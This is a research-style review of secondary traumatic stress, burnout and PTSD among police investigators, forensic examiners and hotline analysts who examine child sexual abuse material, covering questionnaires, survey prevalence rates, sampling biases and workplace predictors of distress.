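# Secondary traumatic stress and job performance among investigators of child sexual abuse material

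## Who examines child sexual abuse material, and what is secondary traumatic stress?

Secondary traumatic stress (STS) is a set of symptoms that a person develops through contact with someone else's trauma. The symptoms resemble those of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), such as intrusive images, avoidance and constant alertness. One group at risk is the police investigators, digital forensic analysts and hotline analysts who examine child sexual abuse material (CSAM). CSAM includes images, videos and other records of the sexual abuse or exploitation of children. These examiners view it to find the children, grade the offences and get the files taken down. Most research on examiners concerns their health. Much less of it concerns their work, including whether repeated exposure makes skilled examiners judge the material less well.

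The same question arises for people who oversee AI systems. Companies pay human reviewers to rate and label what their models produce, some of it violent or sexual, and use the ratings in training and safety decisions. If distress impairs the reviewers' judgement, their errors could end up in the systems they are supposed to check.

### From a seizure or a report to evidence

A case usually starts when police seize a suspect's devices or somebody reports material online. US law requires technology companies to report suspected CSAM once they become aware of it. The reports go to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a clearinghouse that passes them to police in the US and abroad. In Britain, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a not-for-profit hotline, takes reports from the public and also actively searches for the material.

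Either route can produce far more files than anyone could look at. ICE's *Child exploitation task force seizes 10+ million images, videos in second year* reports the 2024 results of one task force in northeast Florida. Its investigators seized 122 devices holding over 10 million images and videos, and identified more than 48,000 of those files, about half of one percent, as CSAM.

Software therefore does the first sorting. Hash matching converts each file into a short string of characters that serves as a digital fingerprint, then compares it with the fingerprints of files already assessed. This removes a lot of repetition. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* (2026), companies submitted 29.4 million images in 2025, of which 48% were unique, and 26.3 million videos, of which 28% were unique. But hash matching cannot identify new files, and IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards*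 adds that changing a single pixel gives an image a different hash. Filtering therefore reduces the amount of material people see, but a larger share of what remains is unfamiliar and still requires difficult decisions.

The examiner then views the file and decides whether it shows a child and whether it crosses the legal threshold, which is not always obvious. In 2025 IWF staff assessed more than 600,000 images and videos from the Child Abuse Image Database, the British police repository. A significant proportion were not criminal, in many cases because the content fell short of the threshold in UK law or because staff could not be completely confident that the person shown was a child. In October 2025 IWF began sorting some of these images into a new "exploitative" category, which includes pictures where assessors feel sure the person is a child but cannot confirm the age. They placed more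 than 72,000 images there in just over two months, and as part of this work they reassessed images that staff had earlier passed as lawful. A changed label can therefore reflect a changed rule rather than a mistake, which makes errors harder to count.

If the material is criminal, the examiner grades it. British examiners use three categories from the sentencing guidelines: Category A includes penetrative sexual activity, Category B covers non-penetrative activity, and Category C covers other indecent images. For a single image, IWF assessors record the highest severity, the age and sex of the youngest child, and the details of any other children. For a video, they record the severity and a few trend indicators but no details of individual children, partly because videos carry a higher welfare risk to the viewer. NCMEC analysts label files by type of content and estimated age range to help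 police decide which reports to open first.

Both organisations check this work. At IWF, a five-person quality assurance team, which reports to a different director from the rest of the hotline, checks the accuracy and consistency of assessments. NCMEC analysts review a file at least three times before its hash is added to the list that technology companies receive. These checks will catch some errors before they do harm outside the organisation. They must also generate records of who disagreed with whom, which is the kind of data a study of distress and accuracy would need.

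The two remaining tasks, identifying victims and writing up the evidence, fall mostly to the police. To identify a victim, investigators look for clues to who and where the child is in the background of a picture, in the file's metadata, or in links to other images of the same child. They have to study slowly and closely material that a hotline analyst may be able to grade and leave. Finally, someone has to record what was on the device, and in which category, in a form that a court will accept. At any of these stages, an examiner may miss something and leave a child in danger, or mistake a lawful image for an illegal one and count it against a defendant.

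### The people and the volume

Investigators run the case. They follow up tips, obtain warrants, arrest and question suspects, and view files. Digital forensic analysts, whom many agencies call forensic examiners, recover files from seized devices and document them. Hotline analysts work outside the police and focus on assessing material and getting it removed.

Researchers have studied back-office police staff less than officers on the street. In *Impact of Traumatic Material on Professionals in Analytical and Secondary Investigative Roles*, Duran and Woodhams (2022) interviewed 40 such staff, 28 of them civilians, in Britain, Canada, Belgium, Spain and the Netherlands. These staff work with material that front-line officers have already collected, and more keeps arriving. Duran and Woodhams argue that they see more trauma, and in greater depth, than first responders do. But the interviewees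 handled many kinds of violent crime, so the findings are only partly about CSAM work.

There seems to be no worldwide count of examiners. The best US figure is for the Internet Crimes Against Children (ICAC) task forces, a national network of specialised units that has supplied many of the research samples. *A Study of Trauma and Resiliency among Forensic Examiners Investigating Child Pornography* (Mitchell Lema, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of investigators in the 61 task forces and their affiliates at over 7,000. The ICAC Task Force Program lists more than 6,200 affiliated agencies in 2026. OJJDP's *Internet Crimes Against Children Task Force Program*, from the Justice Department office that funds the network, reports about 203,467 investigations and more than 12,600 arrests in fiscal year 2024.

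Indiana's task force grew from 470 to 520 officers between January 2025 and February 2026, according to 95.3 MNC's *ISP grows ICAC Task Force to over 500 officers to protect kids* (2026). In 2025 it carried out 3,164 investigations and received 29,635 tips, 38% more than the year before. That is roughly 57 tips per officer, though not every officer will do this work full time.

Hotlines are much smaller. IWF employs 17 analysts, who search for material and respond to reports, and 14 assessors, who grade and label images. IWF's *Annual Report 2025* counts 451,210 reports assessed that year, of which 311,610 contained or led to CSAM. According to IWF's *Where Our Reports Come From*, analysts assess every report by hand. If the 17 analysts shared the reports equally, each would have handled about 26,500, or more than 100 per working day.

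The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, down from almost 36 million in 2023, but this does not necessarily mean that examiners had less to view. More than 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon AI Services, which had detected possible CSAM in AI training data, and these contained no actionable information about offenders or victims. About 77% of all reports involved uploads by users outside the US. The number of files that NCMEC labelled, more than 14.6 million in 2025, is a closer measure of what people view.

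Report counts also depend on the law. A temporary EU rule that let platforms detect CSAM voluntarily expired on April 3, 2026. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* (2026) notes that an earlier gap in the legal basis for detection, which began in December 2020, cut reports for EU countries by about 58%.

### Four overlapping terms

Researchers use several terms, often interchangeably, for the psychological harm this work can cause. One of them, secondary traumatic stress, comes from the psychologist Charles Figley, who had families, friends and professional helpers in mind. *Prevalence of Secondary Traumatic Stress among Social Workers* (Bride, 2007) quotes his definition, which refers to the stress of "helping or wanting to help a traumatized or suffering person". The symptoms fall into three clusters: intrusion (unwanted memories or dreams), avoidance (steering clear of reminders,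 feeling numb) and arousal (poor sleep, irritability, trouble concentrating).

The definition fits examiners a little awkwardly because, unlike a therapist, who sits with the client, an examiner may never meet the child in the picture or learn the child's name. Examiners can still have some kind of engagement with the child at a distance. Of the analysts Duran and Woodhams interviewed, eight pictured the material from the victim's point of view, another fourteen combined the victim's view with their own as analysts, and seven said they did not visualise it at all.

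Irene Lisa McCann and Laurie Anne Pearlman introduced the term "vicarious trauma" in 1990, writing about therapists. It refers to a lasting change in what a worker believes about themselves, other people and the world. A forensic analyst who has come to see every adult as a possible offender, and so can no longer let their children sleep at a friend's house, would have vicarious trauma even if the analyst slept well and had no intrusive memories.

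The term "compassion fatigue" causes the most confusion. Figley, who popularised it in the 1990s, used it to mean much the same thing as STS, but others use it differently. The US Department of Justice's *Wellness Challenges for Law Enforcement Personnel* defines it as losing the ability to empathise after too much exposure, and in the same passage treats STS and vicarious trauma as two names for one condition. A reader comparing studies has to check which questionnaire the researchers used, since the term in the title may not show what they measured.

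Burnout has a separate history and need not involve trauma. Accountants can burn out, and an examiner can burn out from the backlog alone. The psychologist Herbert Freudenberger introduced the term to the clinical literature in 1974, and Christina Maslach and her colleagues developed a way to measure it. Their work began with interviews and observation in health and human services, according to the American Association for Physician Leadership's *How to Measure Burnout Accurately and Ethically*. Burnout has three parts: exhaustion, cynicism or distance from the job, and a reduced sense of being effective.

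Burnout and STS tend to occur together, and both can leave a person tired, irritable and detached. It would still help to separate them when studying judgement, because they may lead to different mistakes. An examiner whose STS shows up as strong avoidance might look too briefly and miss a detail, while one who is hypervigilant might see abuse in an ambiguous picture. An examiner left cynical and exhausted by burnout might stop caring whether the grade is right. These mechanisms are guesses, but a study that measured only general "stress" could not distinguish between them, and opposite errors might cancel out in its averages.

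### Where PTSD comes in

Examiners can qualify for an ordinary diagnosis of PTSD even though their exposure to trauma is indirect. The fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, lists four kinds of exposure that can lead to the disorder, and SAMHSA's *DSM-5 Diagnostic Criteria for PTSD* (2014) reproduces the text. The fourth, criterion A4, is repeated or extreme exposure to aversive details of traumatic events, and one of its two examples is "police officers repeatedly exposed to details of child abuse". The manual excludes exposure through electronic media, television, films or pictures unless it is part of the person's work, as it is for examiners. Epocrates' *DSM-5-TR Diagnostic Criteria for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (2024) shows that the current revision keeps both the example and the exception.

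Besides exposure, the diagnosis requires at least one intrusion symptom, one avoidance symptom, two negative changes in thinking or mood, and two changes in arousal. The symptoms must last more than a month, cause significant distress or impair the person's functioning, and not result from drugs or another illness. One of the listed changes in thinking is a persistent and exaggerated negative belief such as "No one can be trusted", which is very close to what McCann and Pearlman meant by vicarious trauma. The two ideas are therefore less distinct than they were in 1990.

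### How a questionnaire turns symptoms into a label

Research on examiners relies on questionnaires and almost never uses clinical interviews. The most important questionnaire for STS is the Secondary Traumatic Stress Scale (STSS). It has 17 items: five on intrusion, seven on avoidance and five on arousal. Respondents rate how often each was true of them in the past seven days, from 1 (never) to 5 (very often), so totals run from 17 to 85. The items mirror the 17 PTSD symptoms in the DSM-IV, the previous edition of the diagnostic manual; the DSM-5 lists 20. The items also refer to work with traumatised clients, but examiners do not have clients in the usual sense.

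Bride proposed the severity bands that later studies cite. He sent the questionnaire to 600 licensed social workers in one southern US state, received 282 usable responses, and divided the scores into bands by percentile.

| STSS total | Label | Position among the 282 social workers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 28 | Little or no STS | Bottom half |
| 28–37 | Mild | 51st to 75th percentile |
| 38–43 | Moderate | 76th to 90th percentile |
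| 44–48 | High | 91st to 95th percentile |
| 49 and above | Severe | Top 5% |

A "severe" score is higher than the scores of about 95% of a group of American social workers, and is not a clinician's diagnosis of severe illness.

A hypothetical hotline analyst rates the five intrusion items 5, 4, 4, 4 and 3, which adds up to 20. Her avoidance ratings are 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1, or 14 in total, and her arousal ratings are 4, 4, 3, 2 and 2, or 15. Her overall score is 49, which is in the severe band. A score of 48 would have been "high", and 37 would have been "mild".

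Bride also offered a second way to read the answers, which follows the older diagnostic rule. It counts any item rated 3 or more as a symptom and requires at least one intrusion symptom, three avoidance symptoms and two arousal symptoms. The invented analyst has five intrusion, two avoidance and three arousal symptoms. She is one avoidance symptom short of the core criteria for PTSD, even though the same answers put her in the top band. Even if she met those criteria, the questionnaire covers only a single week. It does not establish that her symptoms have lasted a month or that they impair her life or work, and it does not rule out causes other than the job. The Quality Improvement Center for Workforce Development, which works on child welfare staffing, similarly argues that findings across the STS literature do not fully capture PTSD until researchers measure duration and impairment.

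Bride's third suggestion was a cut-off of 38, at or above which a person might have PTSD due to STS. Its sensitivity was 93% and its specificity 91%, but he calculated both against the symptom-counting rule, using the same answers from the same people, with no clinical interview for comparison. Of the 282 social workers, 43 met the rule. The cut-off would catch about 40 of them and also flag about 22 of the other 239, so roughly a third of the people flagged would not meet even the rule. The cut-off is a reasonable way to decide whom to offer a conversation with a clinician, but it is likely to overestimate how many examiners are ill.

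The Maslach Burnout Inventory is the best-known measure of burnout. The version for human services, which the publisher also recommends for police, has 22 items, and the general version has 16. Each gives three scores rather than an overall total. Older studies often report the percentage of staff with "high" burnout, using cut-offs that earlier editions of the manual set by dividing a reference population into thirds. The 2016 edition dropped these cut-offs because they had no diagnostic validity. In *Maslach Burnout Inventory*, Maslach, Jackson and colleagues now recommend profiles based on the combination of scores. A person high in exhaustion alone is "overextended", while the burnout profile also requires high cynicism. The distinction may matter here because Maslach and colleagues link poor job performance more clearly to cynicism than to exhaustion.

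The Professional Quality of Life scale (ProQOL) measures burnout, STS and compassion satisfaction, the pleasure a person takes in helping. It has 30 items, and its STS section used to be called "compassion fatigue", which explains some of the confusion in the literature. In ProQOL's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the scale's owners advise against combining the three scores, say the scale does not give a diagnosis, and prefer continuous scores to cut-offs. Cut-offs are still in circulation, however. ICSEW's *ProQOL Self Assessment Tool* (2024), a handout on a Washington State government site, suggests that anyone scoring above 41 on the STS section think about what at work may be frightening them.

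The PTSD Checklist for DSM-5 (PCL-5) measures general post-traumatic stress symptoms (PTSS). Unless researchers direct respondents to a particular event, a high score may reflect a car accident or a violent arrest rather than exposure to CSAM. Respondents rate 20 symptoms over the past month from 0 to 4, for a maximum of 80. The usual cut-off for probable PTSD is 31 to 33, but *PTSD Checklist for DSM-5*, from the International Society for Traumatic Stress Studies (ISTSS), notes that validation studies have recommended cut-offs from 28 to 37 and that a structured clinical interview remains the standard for diagnosis. In their survey of US examiners, Mitchell Lema and colleagues used a shortened form with four items scored from 1 to 5. Its maximum is 20, so the usual cut-off does not apply. They measured burnout with an adapted version of the Burnout Measure, so those scores cannot be compared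 directly with results from the Maslach inventory.

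## How common are secondary traumatic stress and burnout among these workers?

Most examiners who take part in surveys report few or mild symptoms. *Wellbeing Among Police Personnel Investigating Online Child Sexual Abuse* (Lundmark, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025), a review of 33 studies, estimates that roughly 20 to 30% have high or severe symptoms, depending on the sample. This is the best single estimate available, but figures from individual surveys range from about 3% to 30%. Much of this variation comes from differences in how researchers asked about symptoms and which examiners they reached.

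### How the review arrived at 20 to 30%

Lundmark and colleagues searched four databases in September 2024 for peer-reviewed papers in English from 2000 onwards. A paper had to present original data, concern police personnel who work on online child sexual abuse, and report on their wellbeing. After removing duplicates, the team had 739 records. Two researchers screened the titles and abstracts independently. The team then read 36 papers in full, kept 28, and found five more in the reference lists. Twenty of the 33 papers are cross-sectional surveys, which each person answers once, and most of the others are interview studies.

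This was a scoping review, which maps what a field has studied. The researchers did not pool the results statistically, so the 20 to 30% is their reading of several surveys that used different questionnaires. That range covers burnout, depression and anxiety as well as STS. The review included only police personnel, so it gives no rate for hotline analysts such as those at IWF, who may view more files in a day than many investigators do.

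The 33 papers contain less independent evidence than their number suggests because several analyse the same people. Three use the same sample of about 600 members of US ICAC task forces, and five more use one later survey of about 500 American investigators and forensic examiners. The 20 survey papers therefore draw on only 14 samples, seven of them from ICAC task forces. Some officers may have answered more than one of those seven surveys.

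The people counted as investigators in the survey of 500 varied widely in how often they viewed CSAM. *The mental health of officials who regularly examine child sexual abuse material* (Mitchell, Gewirtz-Meydan and colleagues, 2023) reports that 18% of respondents viewed it nearly every day in a typical month, 54% on several days, and 7% not at all. Many had other duties, and 43% also worked on homicides. An average score for the group therefore combines heavy viewers with people who seldom look at the material, and some of the trauma it reflects will have come from other crimes.

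### Surveys that used the Secondary Traumatic Stress Scale

Surveys that used the STSS are the easiest to compare because Bride's severity bands come with a reference group of social workers, who were themselves working with traumatised people. About 5% of the social workers scored "severe" and 10% scored "high" or above. A survey of examiners shows something unusual only if its percentages are higher than these.

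*Secondary Traumatic Stress and Burnout among Law Enforcement Investigators* (Perez, Jones and colleagues, 2010) is the earliest and smallest of the main surveys. It covered 28 of the 33 eligible investigators at a US federal agency, all of whom did computer forensics work on child pornography cases. Five (18%) had high STS and another five had moderate STS. The average score was about 36, near the top of the "mild" band.

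Burnout looked more widespread. Fifteen of the 28 investigators (54%) scored high on exhaustion and 12 (43%) on cynicism. If the older Maslach cut-offs applied here, about a third of an ordinary workforce would score "high", so the figure for cynicism would be not far above normal, while the figure for exhaustion would stand out more. The same investigators scored high on professional efficacy, meaning they felt their work made a difference, even though many were exhausted.

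Perez and colleagues also found that investigators with greater exposure to disturbing media had more STS and cynicism. Those with higher STS and burnout scores were more protective of their families, more distrustful of people in general, more reliant on co-workers and more inclined to leave their jobs. A single survey cannot show which came first. Exposure may have made some investigators distrustful, or those who were already distrustful may have found the same exposure harder to bear.

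The 18% is also very imprecise because only 28 investigators responded. If they were a random sample of similar investigators, the 95% interval would run from about 8% to about 36%. The lower end is slightly below the rate among Bride's social workers, and the upper end is more than three times that rate. The interval comes from the Wilson method, which suits small samples. It pulls the observed proportion (5 ÷ 28 = 0.179) towards one half, which gives a midpoint of 0.217, with a margin of 0.139 on either side.

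The range for the agency itself is narrower because only five eligible people did not answer. The agency's rate of high STS was between 15% (5 of 33), if none of those five had it, and 30% (10 of 33), if all of them did. Few later surveys allow this calculation, because their researchers did not know how many people had received the invitation.

Bourke and Craun (2014), in *Secondary Traumatic Stress among Internet Crimes against Children Task Force Personnel*, surveyed a much larger sample of about 600. Most respondents had mild symptoms or none, but 15% scored in the severe band, three times the share among Bride's social workers. About a quarter scored high or severe, compared with 10% of the social workers. Sampling error is small with this many respondents, and the 95% confidence interval around the 15% figure is about 12% to 18%.

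In a second paper, Bourke and Craun compared their American respondents with 288 British investigators. The British did somewhat better: 10.4% were in the severe band, compared with 15.3% of the Americans, and 37% had little or no STS, compared with 26%. A later survey is evidence against the idea that British working conditions protect investigators. In *UK-based digital forensic investigators and the impact of exposure to traumatic material*, Gullon-Scott and Johnson (2024) surveyed 114 digital forensic investigators recruited through the Forensic Capability Network, which supports forensic work in British policing. Their mean score was in the moderate range, which on Bride's bands is higher than the scores of three quarters of the social workers he studied, and 29.9% reported high to severe STS.

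The two British results may differ because forensic investigators, who recover and document the files themselves, have a harder time than other examiners. But Gullon-Scott and Johnson acknowledge that people under high stress may have been more willing to take part, and a difference in who volunteered could account for much of the gap.

### Surveys that used other measures

Brady (2017), in *Crimes Against Caring*, also studied task force members. He analysed 433 responses for STS, burnout and compassion satisfaction, the three things the ProQOL measures. Nearly one in four respondents had low compassion satisfaction together with high STS and burnout. Later writers have repeated the figure more loosely, as one in four with high STS. If Brady's figure refers to people who had all three problems, the share with high STS, with or without the other two, must be at least as large.

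*How we can protect the protectors* (Redmond, Conway and colleagues, 2023) reports different results from a large survey of UK police officers and staff who routinely worked on child sexual abuse and exploitation. The analysis included 661 of the 1,056 anonymous online responses collected between February and August 2022. It excluded 186 people who failed an attention check, 156 who completed less than half the survey, and others who answered too fast or refused consent. About a quarter of the 661 scored in the clinical range for depression and anxiety. Only 3.3% met the criteria for PTSD, and 5.4% met those for complex PTSD, which also involves lasting problems with emotions, self-image and relationships.

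Lee, Conway and colleagues, in *Protecting the protectors*, analysed the same 661 people and concluded that this group had substantially elevated rates of depression and anxiety but not of PTSD. This matters for understanding how the work affects judgement, since most of the literature on examiners concentrates on trauma symptoms. However, the finding does not settle how examiners fare, because the survey was open to anyone who regularly dealt with these cases, including officers who interview children and suspects and may see few images.

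A smaller survey from north-west England shows a similar contrast between trauma symptoms and mood. Easton, Synnott and colleagues (2025), in *Coping with the toll of child sexual abuse investigations*, collected ProQOL scores from 68 police personnel between September 2020 and February 2021. Two people (2.9%) had high STS and one (1.5%) had high burnout. Of the 60 people whose depression results are broken down, 16 (27%) had moderate or severe symptoms on a standard questionnaire. The average depression score was higher than in a general police sample. The survey took place during the pandemic, which may have lowered people's mood independently of the job.

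Only 30 of the 68 had ever seen abuse images in their work. Easton and colleagues found no significant difference in STS between those 30 and the other 38, but with groups this small they could have detected only a large one.

In a British survey of 126 internet child abuse investigators, published in 2016, Noreen Tehrani found lower mean levels of anxiety and depression than in other occupations. She was mainly interested in who is at risk, and looked at how personality related to symptoms.

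Other recent surveys add little on how common the symptoms are. In *Exposure to traumatic material in criminal justice analysts and investigators*, Cullen and Duran (2026) searched the literature up to January 2026 and reviewed 62 studies of analysts, forensic staff, call takers and others exposed to trauma indirectly. They found two 2025 surveys of people close to this work. Potz and colleagues surveyed 73 Canadian investigators of child exploitation, and Tyagi and Seigfried-Spellar surveyed 94 American digital forensic examiners. Cullen and Duran link the Canadian sample with STS and the American one with PTSD, but give no rates for either.

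Cullen and Duran count 25 studies that reported STS, 22 that reported PTSD symptoms and 22 that reported burnout. A study can be counted even if only a few of its participants had symptoms, so these totals show how often researchers have found a problem but give little indication of how many workers have it. The rates they give for clinically significant PTSD range from 3.5 to 17% and come from studies of crime scene staff and emergency call takers. The British figures for PTSD and complex PTSD, at most 8.7% combined, fall within that range.

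| Survey | Respondents | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | 28 US federal investigators | STSS; burnout scales | 18% high STS; 54% high exhaustion; 43% high cynicism |
| Bourke and Craun | About 600 US task force personnel | STSS | 15% severe; about 25% high or severe |
| Brady | 433 US task force personnel | STS, burnout and compassion satisfaction | Nearly 25% with high STS and burnout and low satisfaction |
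| Redmond and colleagues | 661 UK police officers and staff | PTSD criteria; depression and anxiety | 3.3% PTSD; 5.4% complex PTSD; about 25% in the clinical range for depression and anxiety |
| Gullon-Scott and Johnson | 114 UK digital forensic investigators | STS severity bands | 29.9% high to severe |
| Easton and colleagues | 68 police personnel in north-west England | ProQOL | 2.9% high STS; 1.5% high burnout |

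### Detectives who mostly interview people

Two British surveys are often cited alongside these studies, although the detectives in them mainly talk to victims, witnesses and suspects. Lundmark and colleagues included neither among the 33 studies they reviewed, because they required each study to have a clear link to online material.

Hurrell, Draycott and Andrews (2018), in *Secondary traumatic stress in police officers investigating childhood sexual abuse*, surveyed 101 officers from child abuse investigation units in England and Wales. Officers who had conducted more interviews in the past six months, the study's measure of exposure, had higher secondary traumatic stress. According to Redmond and colleagues, 35% of the 101 officers would have met the criteria for PTSD.

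The second survey covered 63 detectives in the family protection units of one British force. Cullen and Duran report that about half had some degree of STS and that 11% were in the high or severe bands, nearly the same share as among the social workers Bride studied. The detectives' average score was just under 30, several points below the average for the investigators Perez and colleagues studied.

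Comparing these detectives with examiners is unlikely to show how much harm the images do. The two groups of detectives do similar work, yet one group's rate is three times the other's, measured on different criteria. A difference between detectives and examiners could therefore arise without any effect of the images. The detectives are also not an unexposed comparison group, because they hear children describe abuse and, unlike many examiners, meet the victims in person.

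### Comparisons with other police

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Australia. Tomyn and colleagues (2015) compared 139 investigators of internet child exploitation with 102 other police and with survey data from 55,697 Australian adults. According to Lundmark and colleagues' summary, the investigators' wellbeing did not differ substantially from that of other police and was higher than the adult population's. A related study by Wortley and colleagues (2014) included 188 investigators and 106 comparison officers. Cullen and Duran list it among the studies that found PTSD symptoms were no more common in investigators than in front-line staff.

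Unlike most of the American surveys, these studies include a comparison group from the same occupation. Without one, a rate of 20% could reflect the shifts, violence and staff shortages of police work in general rather than work with CSAM. Easton and colleagues found that their respondents' ProQOL scores resembled those of police at large. They suspect that workload and poor support affect wellbeing more than the type of case does, but they advise caution because their sample was small and varied.

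Tomyn and colleagues' result doesn't rule out harm. They measured how people felt about their lives overall, and an investigator could be content with life but still have intrusive images several times a week. The comparison with the general population also favors the police, since officers have jobs and have usually passed some form of health screening. The comparison with other officers is fairer, but those officers are exposed to trauma too, so investigators could be no worse off than their colleagues and still be distressed enough for it to affect their work.

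Not all comparisons favour the investigators. In their review, Lundmark and colleagues cite another survey in which investigators' STS and burnout were judged to be high compared with those of social workers and forensic interviewers of abused children. The answer therefore depends on the comparison group, since the same investigators could have typical levels of both for police but high levels compared with social workers.

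### Why the rates differ so much

The scales' different cutoffs explain part of the gap between Easton and colleagues' 2.9% and Gullon-Scott and Johnson's 29.9%. An STSS total of 49 counts as "severe", which is an average answer of 2.9 across 17 items, just below "occasionally". A "high" STS score on the ProQOL takes at least 42 points from ten items, an average of 4.2, or slightly more than "often". An examiner who chose the middle answer to every question would score 51 on the STSS, which is severe, but 30 on the ProQOL, which is moderate. The two percentages therefore can't be read as a tenfold difference in secondary traumatic stress, even before allowing for the different people who answered.

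A high total symptom score does not meet diagnostic criteria unless the person also has the right combination of symptoms. This probably explains part of the difference between the 3.3% rate of PTSD in the British survey of 661 people and the STS rates found elsewhere. It cannot explain all the differences, because 35% of Hurrell and colleagues' sample met some form of PTSD criteria.

Nearly all of these people volunteered to take part, which could also make the reported rates too high or too low. Suppose 20 of 100 examiners are badly distressed. If 60% of the distressed examiners and 30% of the others reply, the researchers will hear from 12 distressed people and 24 others, and report a rate of 33% instead of the true 20%. If the response rates are reversed, they will hear from 6 distressed people and 48 others, and report 11%.

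Researchers disagree about the direction of this bias. Redmond and colleagues think people with bad experiences of workplace support may have been more eager to take part, and Gullon-Scott and Johnson have the same concern about people under stress. Easton and colleagues suspect that their study missed the most isolated and distressed officers, because the invitation passed from colleague to colleague. They estimate that they reached between a third and a half of their target population, but they could not calculate an exact response rate because of how they recruited.

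The sex of the respondents is weak evidence that the volunteers were unusual. Women made up 57% of Redmond and colleagues' sample but only about 32% of police officers in England and Wales, although the figures are not strictly comparable because the sample also included civilian staff. The imbalance alone is unlikely to have distorted the rates much, because the researchers found no significant difference between men and women on any mental health outcome. However, whatever made women more willing to reply could also have attracted people with particular experiences.

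People who do reply may also play down their symptoms. The officers and staff in Redmond and colleagues' survey described pressure to seem strong in front of colleagues, worry that asking for help would damage their job prospects, and doubt that their employer would keep it confidential. People who hide distress from occupational health for these reasons may also underreport it in a survey. Anonymity helps, but invitations to both this survey and Easton and colleagues' came through senior police channels, so wary officers might not have believed their answers were anonymous. Underreporting would make the published rates too low.

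Finally, every survey of serving staff misses most of the people who have already left because of the job, a problem called survivorship bias. Suppose 100 people start as examiners and 30 develop severe symptoms. Half of those 30 leave, along with 7 of the other 70. A survey of the 78 who remain will find 15 with severe symptoms, or 19%, though 30% of those who started developed them. Surveys may also miss people who are on sick leave when the invitation arrives. Redmond and colleagues kept 18 people who had recently retired or moved off these investigations, but they made up under 3% of the sample.

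There is some reason to think this happens. Perez and colleagues found that investigators with more symptoms were more inclined to leave, and Lundmark and colleagues also linked STS to turnover intentions, though people who intend to leave don't always do so. In the survey of 500 Americans, 45% had worked on CSAM cases for three years or less and only 7% for more than 15. High turnover could explain this pattern, but so could the rapid growth of the task forces.

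Researchers could measure attrition by following examiners from their first day and tracing those who leave. Only two of the 62 studies Cullen and Duran reviewed followed people over time. The longer one spent three years following US marshals' staff, some of whom coordinated sex offender investigations, rather than people who spend their days viewing CSAM.

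## What predicts distress: the material, the workplace or the person?

Researchers have mostly found a weak relationship, or none, between how much CSAM examiners view and their symptoms. Symptoms are more closely related to how much control examiners have over their work and how their agency treats them, and perhaps to the kind of material they see. But even the best of these predictors explains only a small part of the difference in symptoms between examiners.

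### How much people view

The most detailed evidence comes from the survey of 500 American investigators and forensic examiners reported in *The mental health of officials who regularly examine child sexual abuse material*. The researchers ran the anonymous survey between July and December 2021 and recruited participants through ICAC task force meetings, a mailing list and a national training centre. Of the 698 participants, they kept those who had viewed CSAM at work and answered at least 85% of the questions.

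Respondents reported how long they had worked on CSAM cases, how many days a month they viewed the material, and how many images and videos they saw. In a typical month, 17% viewed at least 10,000 still images and 12% viewed at least 5,000 videos. Respondents also rated how often they saw each of 12 types of content, including very young children, violence beyond the sexual assault, and recordings with sound. The researchers compared these answers with scores for depression and anxiety, PTSS, and satisfaction with life.

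The table gives some of the results. The standardised coefficient, β, works like a correlation here, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Positive figures mean that a factor is associated with more symptoms.

| Factor | Depression and anxiety (β) | PTSS (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Years working on CSAM cases | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Days per month viewing CSAM | 0.02 | −0.03 |
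| 10,000 or more images a month | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 5,000 or more videos a month | 0.10* | 0.04 |
| Often viewing violent material | −0.04 | 0.09* |
| Control over assigned work | −0.19* | −0.16* |
| Learning how cases ended | −0.13* | −0.16* |
| Respect from the agency | −0.19* | −0.23* |
| Officer wellness programme | −0.21* | −0.14* |

*Statistically significant at the 5% level.

Violent material was the only type of content associated with more post-traumatic stress symptoms (PTSS), and the relationship was very weak. The correlation was 0.09, which means the two measures shared less than 1% of their variation. A respondent one standard deviation above average in viewing violent material would score about a quarter of a point higher on the PTSS scale, which runs from 4 to 20 and had a standard deviation of 2.78 in this sample.

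Even that quarter of a point may be due to chance. The researchers tested 17 measures of exposure against three outcomes, 51 tests in all. Chance alone would produce two or three significant results at the 5% level, and they found two, for violent material and for large numbers of videos. The result for violence persisted, however, when they adjusted for working conditions and other factors (β = 0.10). If the 500 were a random sample, the 95% interval around 0.09 would run from almost zero to about 0.18, so violent material could account for at most about 3% of the variation in PTSS.

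These results make it unlikely that symptoms rise steeply with the number of images viewed, but they do not show that viewing is harmless. Everyone in the survey had viewed CSAM at work, so the survey had no unexposed comparison group. If most of the harm comes from the first few hundred images, symptoms would differ little between people who view 2,000 images a month and people who view 10,000. Supervisors may also give fewer images to staff who are struggling, which would hide a real effect by leaving the most resilient people with the largest workloads.

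A further difficulty is that respondents chose which stressful experience from the past month their PTSS answers would describe. Mitchell, Gewirtz-Meydan and colleagues (2024) report in *Exposure to Child Sexual Abuse Materials Among Law Enforcement Investigative Personnel* that only 11% chose reviewing CSAM, while 54% chose something else at work and 28% chose something outside it. This suggests that the images are seldom the main thing on examiners' minds. It also means that most of the PTSS scores describe reactions to something other than CSAM, so there is little reason to expect them to correlate with the amount of CSAM viewed.

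Mitchell and colleagues also used a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar exposure and symptoms. Of the 119 people with high exposure, 49 (41%) were in a group with high symptoms, compared with 66 (32%) of the 208 with low exposure. All 201 people with average exposure were in a single group with low symptoms. These percentages are not reliable rates, because the method produced no group for people with average exposure and high symptoms and so put any such people in other groups. The groups also add up to 528 people, although the paper gives its sample as 500, and the extra 28 may be respondents who had not viewed CSAM. Still, the 66 people with low exposure and high symptoms are hard to explain if the images are the main cause.

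### Conditions at work

The workplace factors in the table have larger coefficients than any measure of exposure. Respondents had fewer symptoms if they had some say over which work they received, usually learned how their cases ended, felt that their agency respected people who do this work, or had access to an officer wellness programme. In interviews, investigators have also described organisational problems as a bigger source of stress than the material.

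Many of these factors go together, since an agency that respects its examiners is also more likely to update them on their cases. When the researchers tested them all in one model, most of the coefficients shrank. The wellness programme still predicted fewer symptoms on both scales. Control over work still predicted depression and anxiety, while respect and learning how cases ended still predicted PTSS. Staff meetings about reactions to CSAM and daily chances to debrief, which had predicted fewer symptoms when tested separately, were no longer significant.

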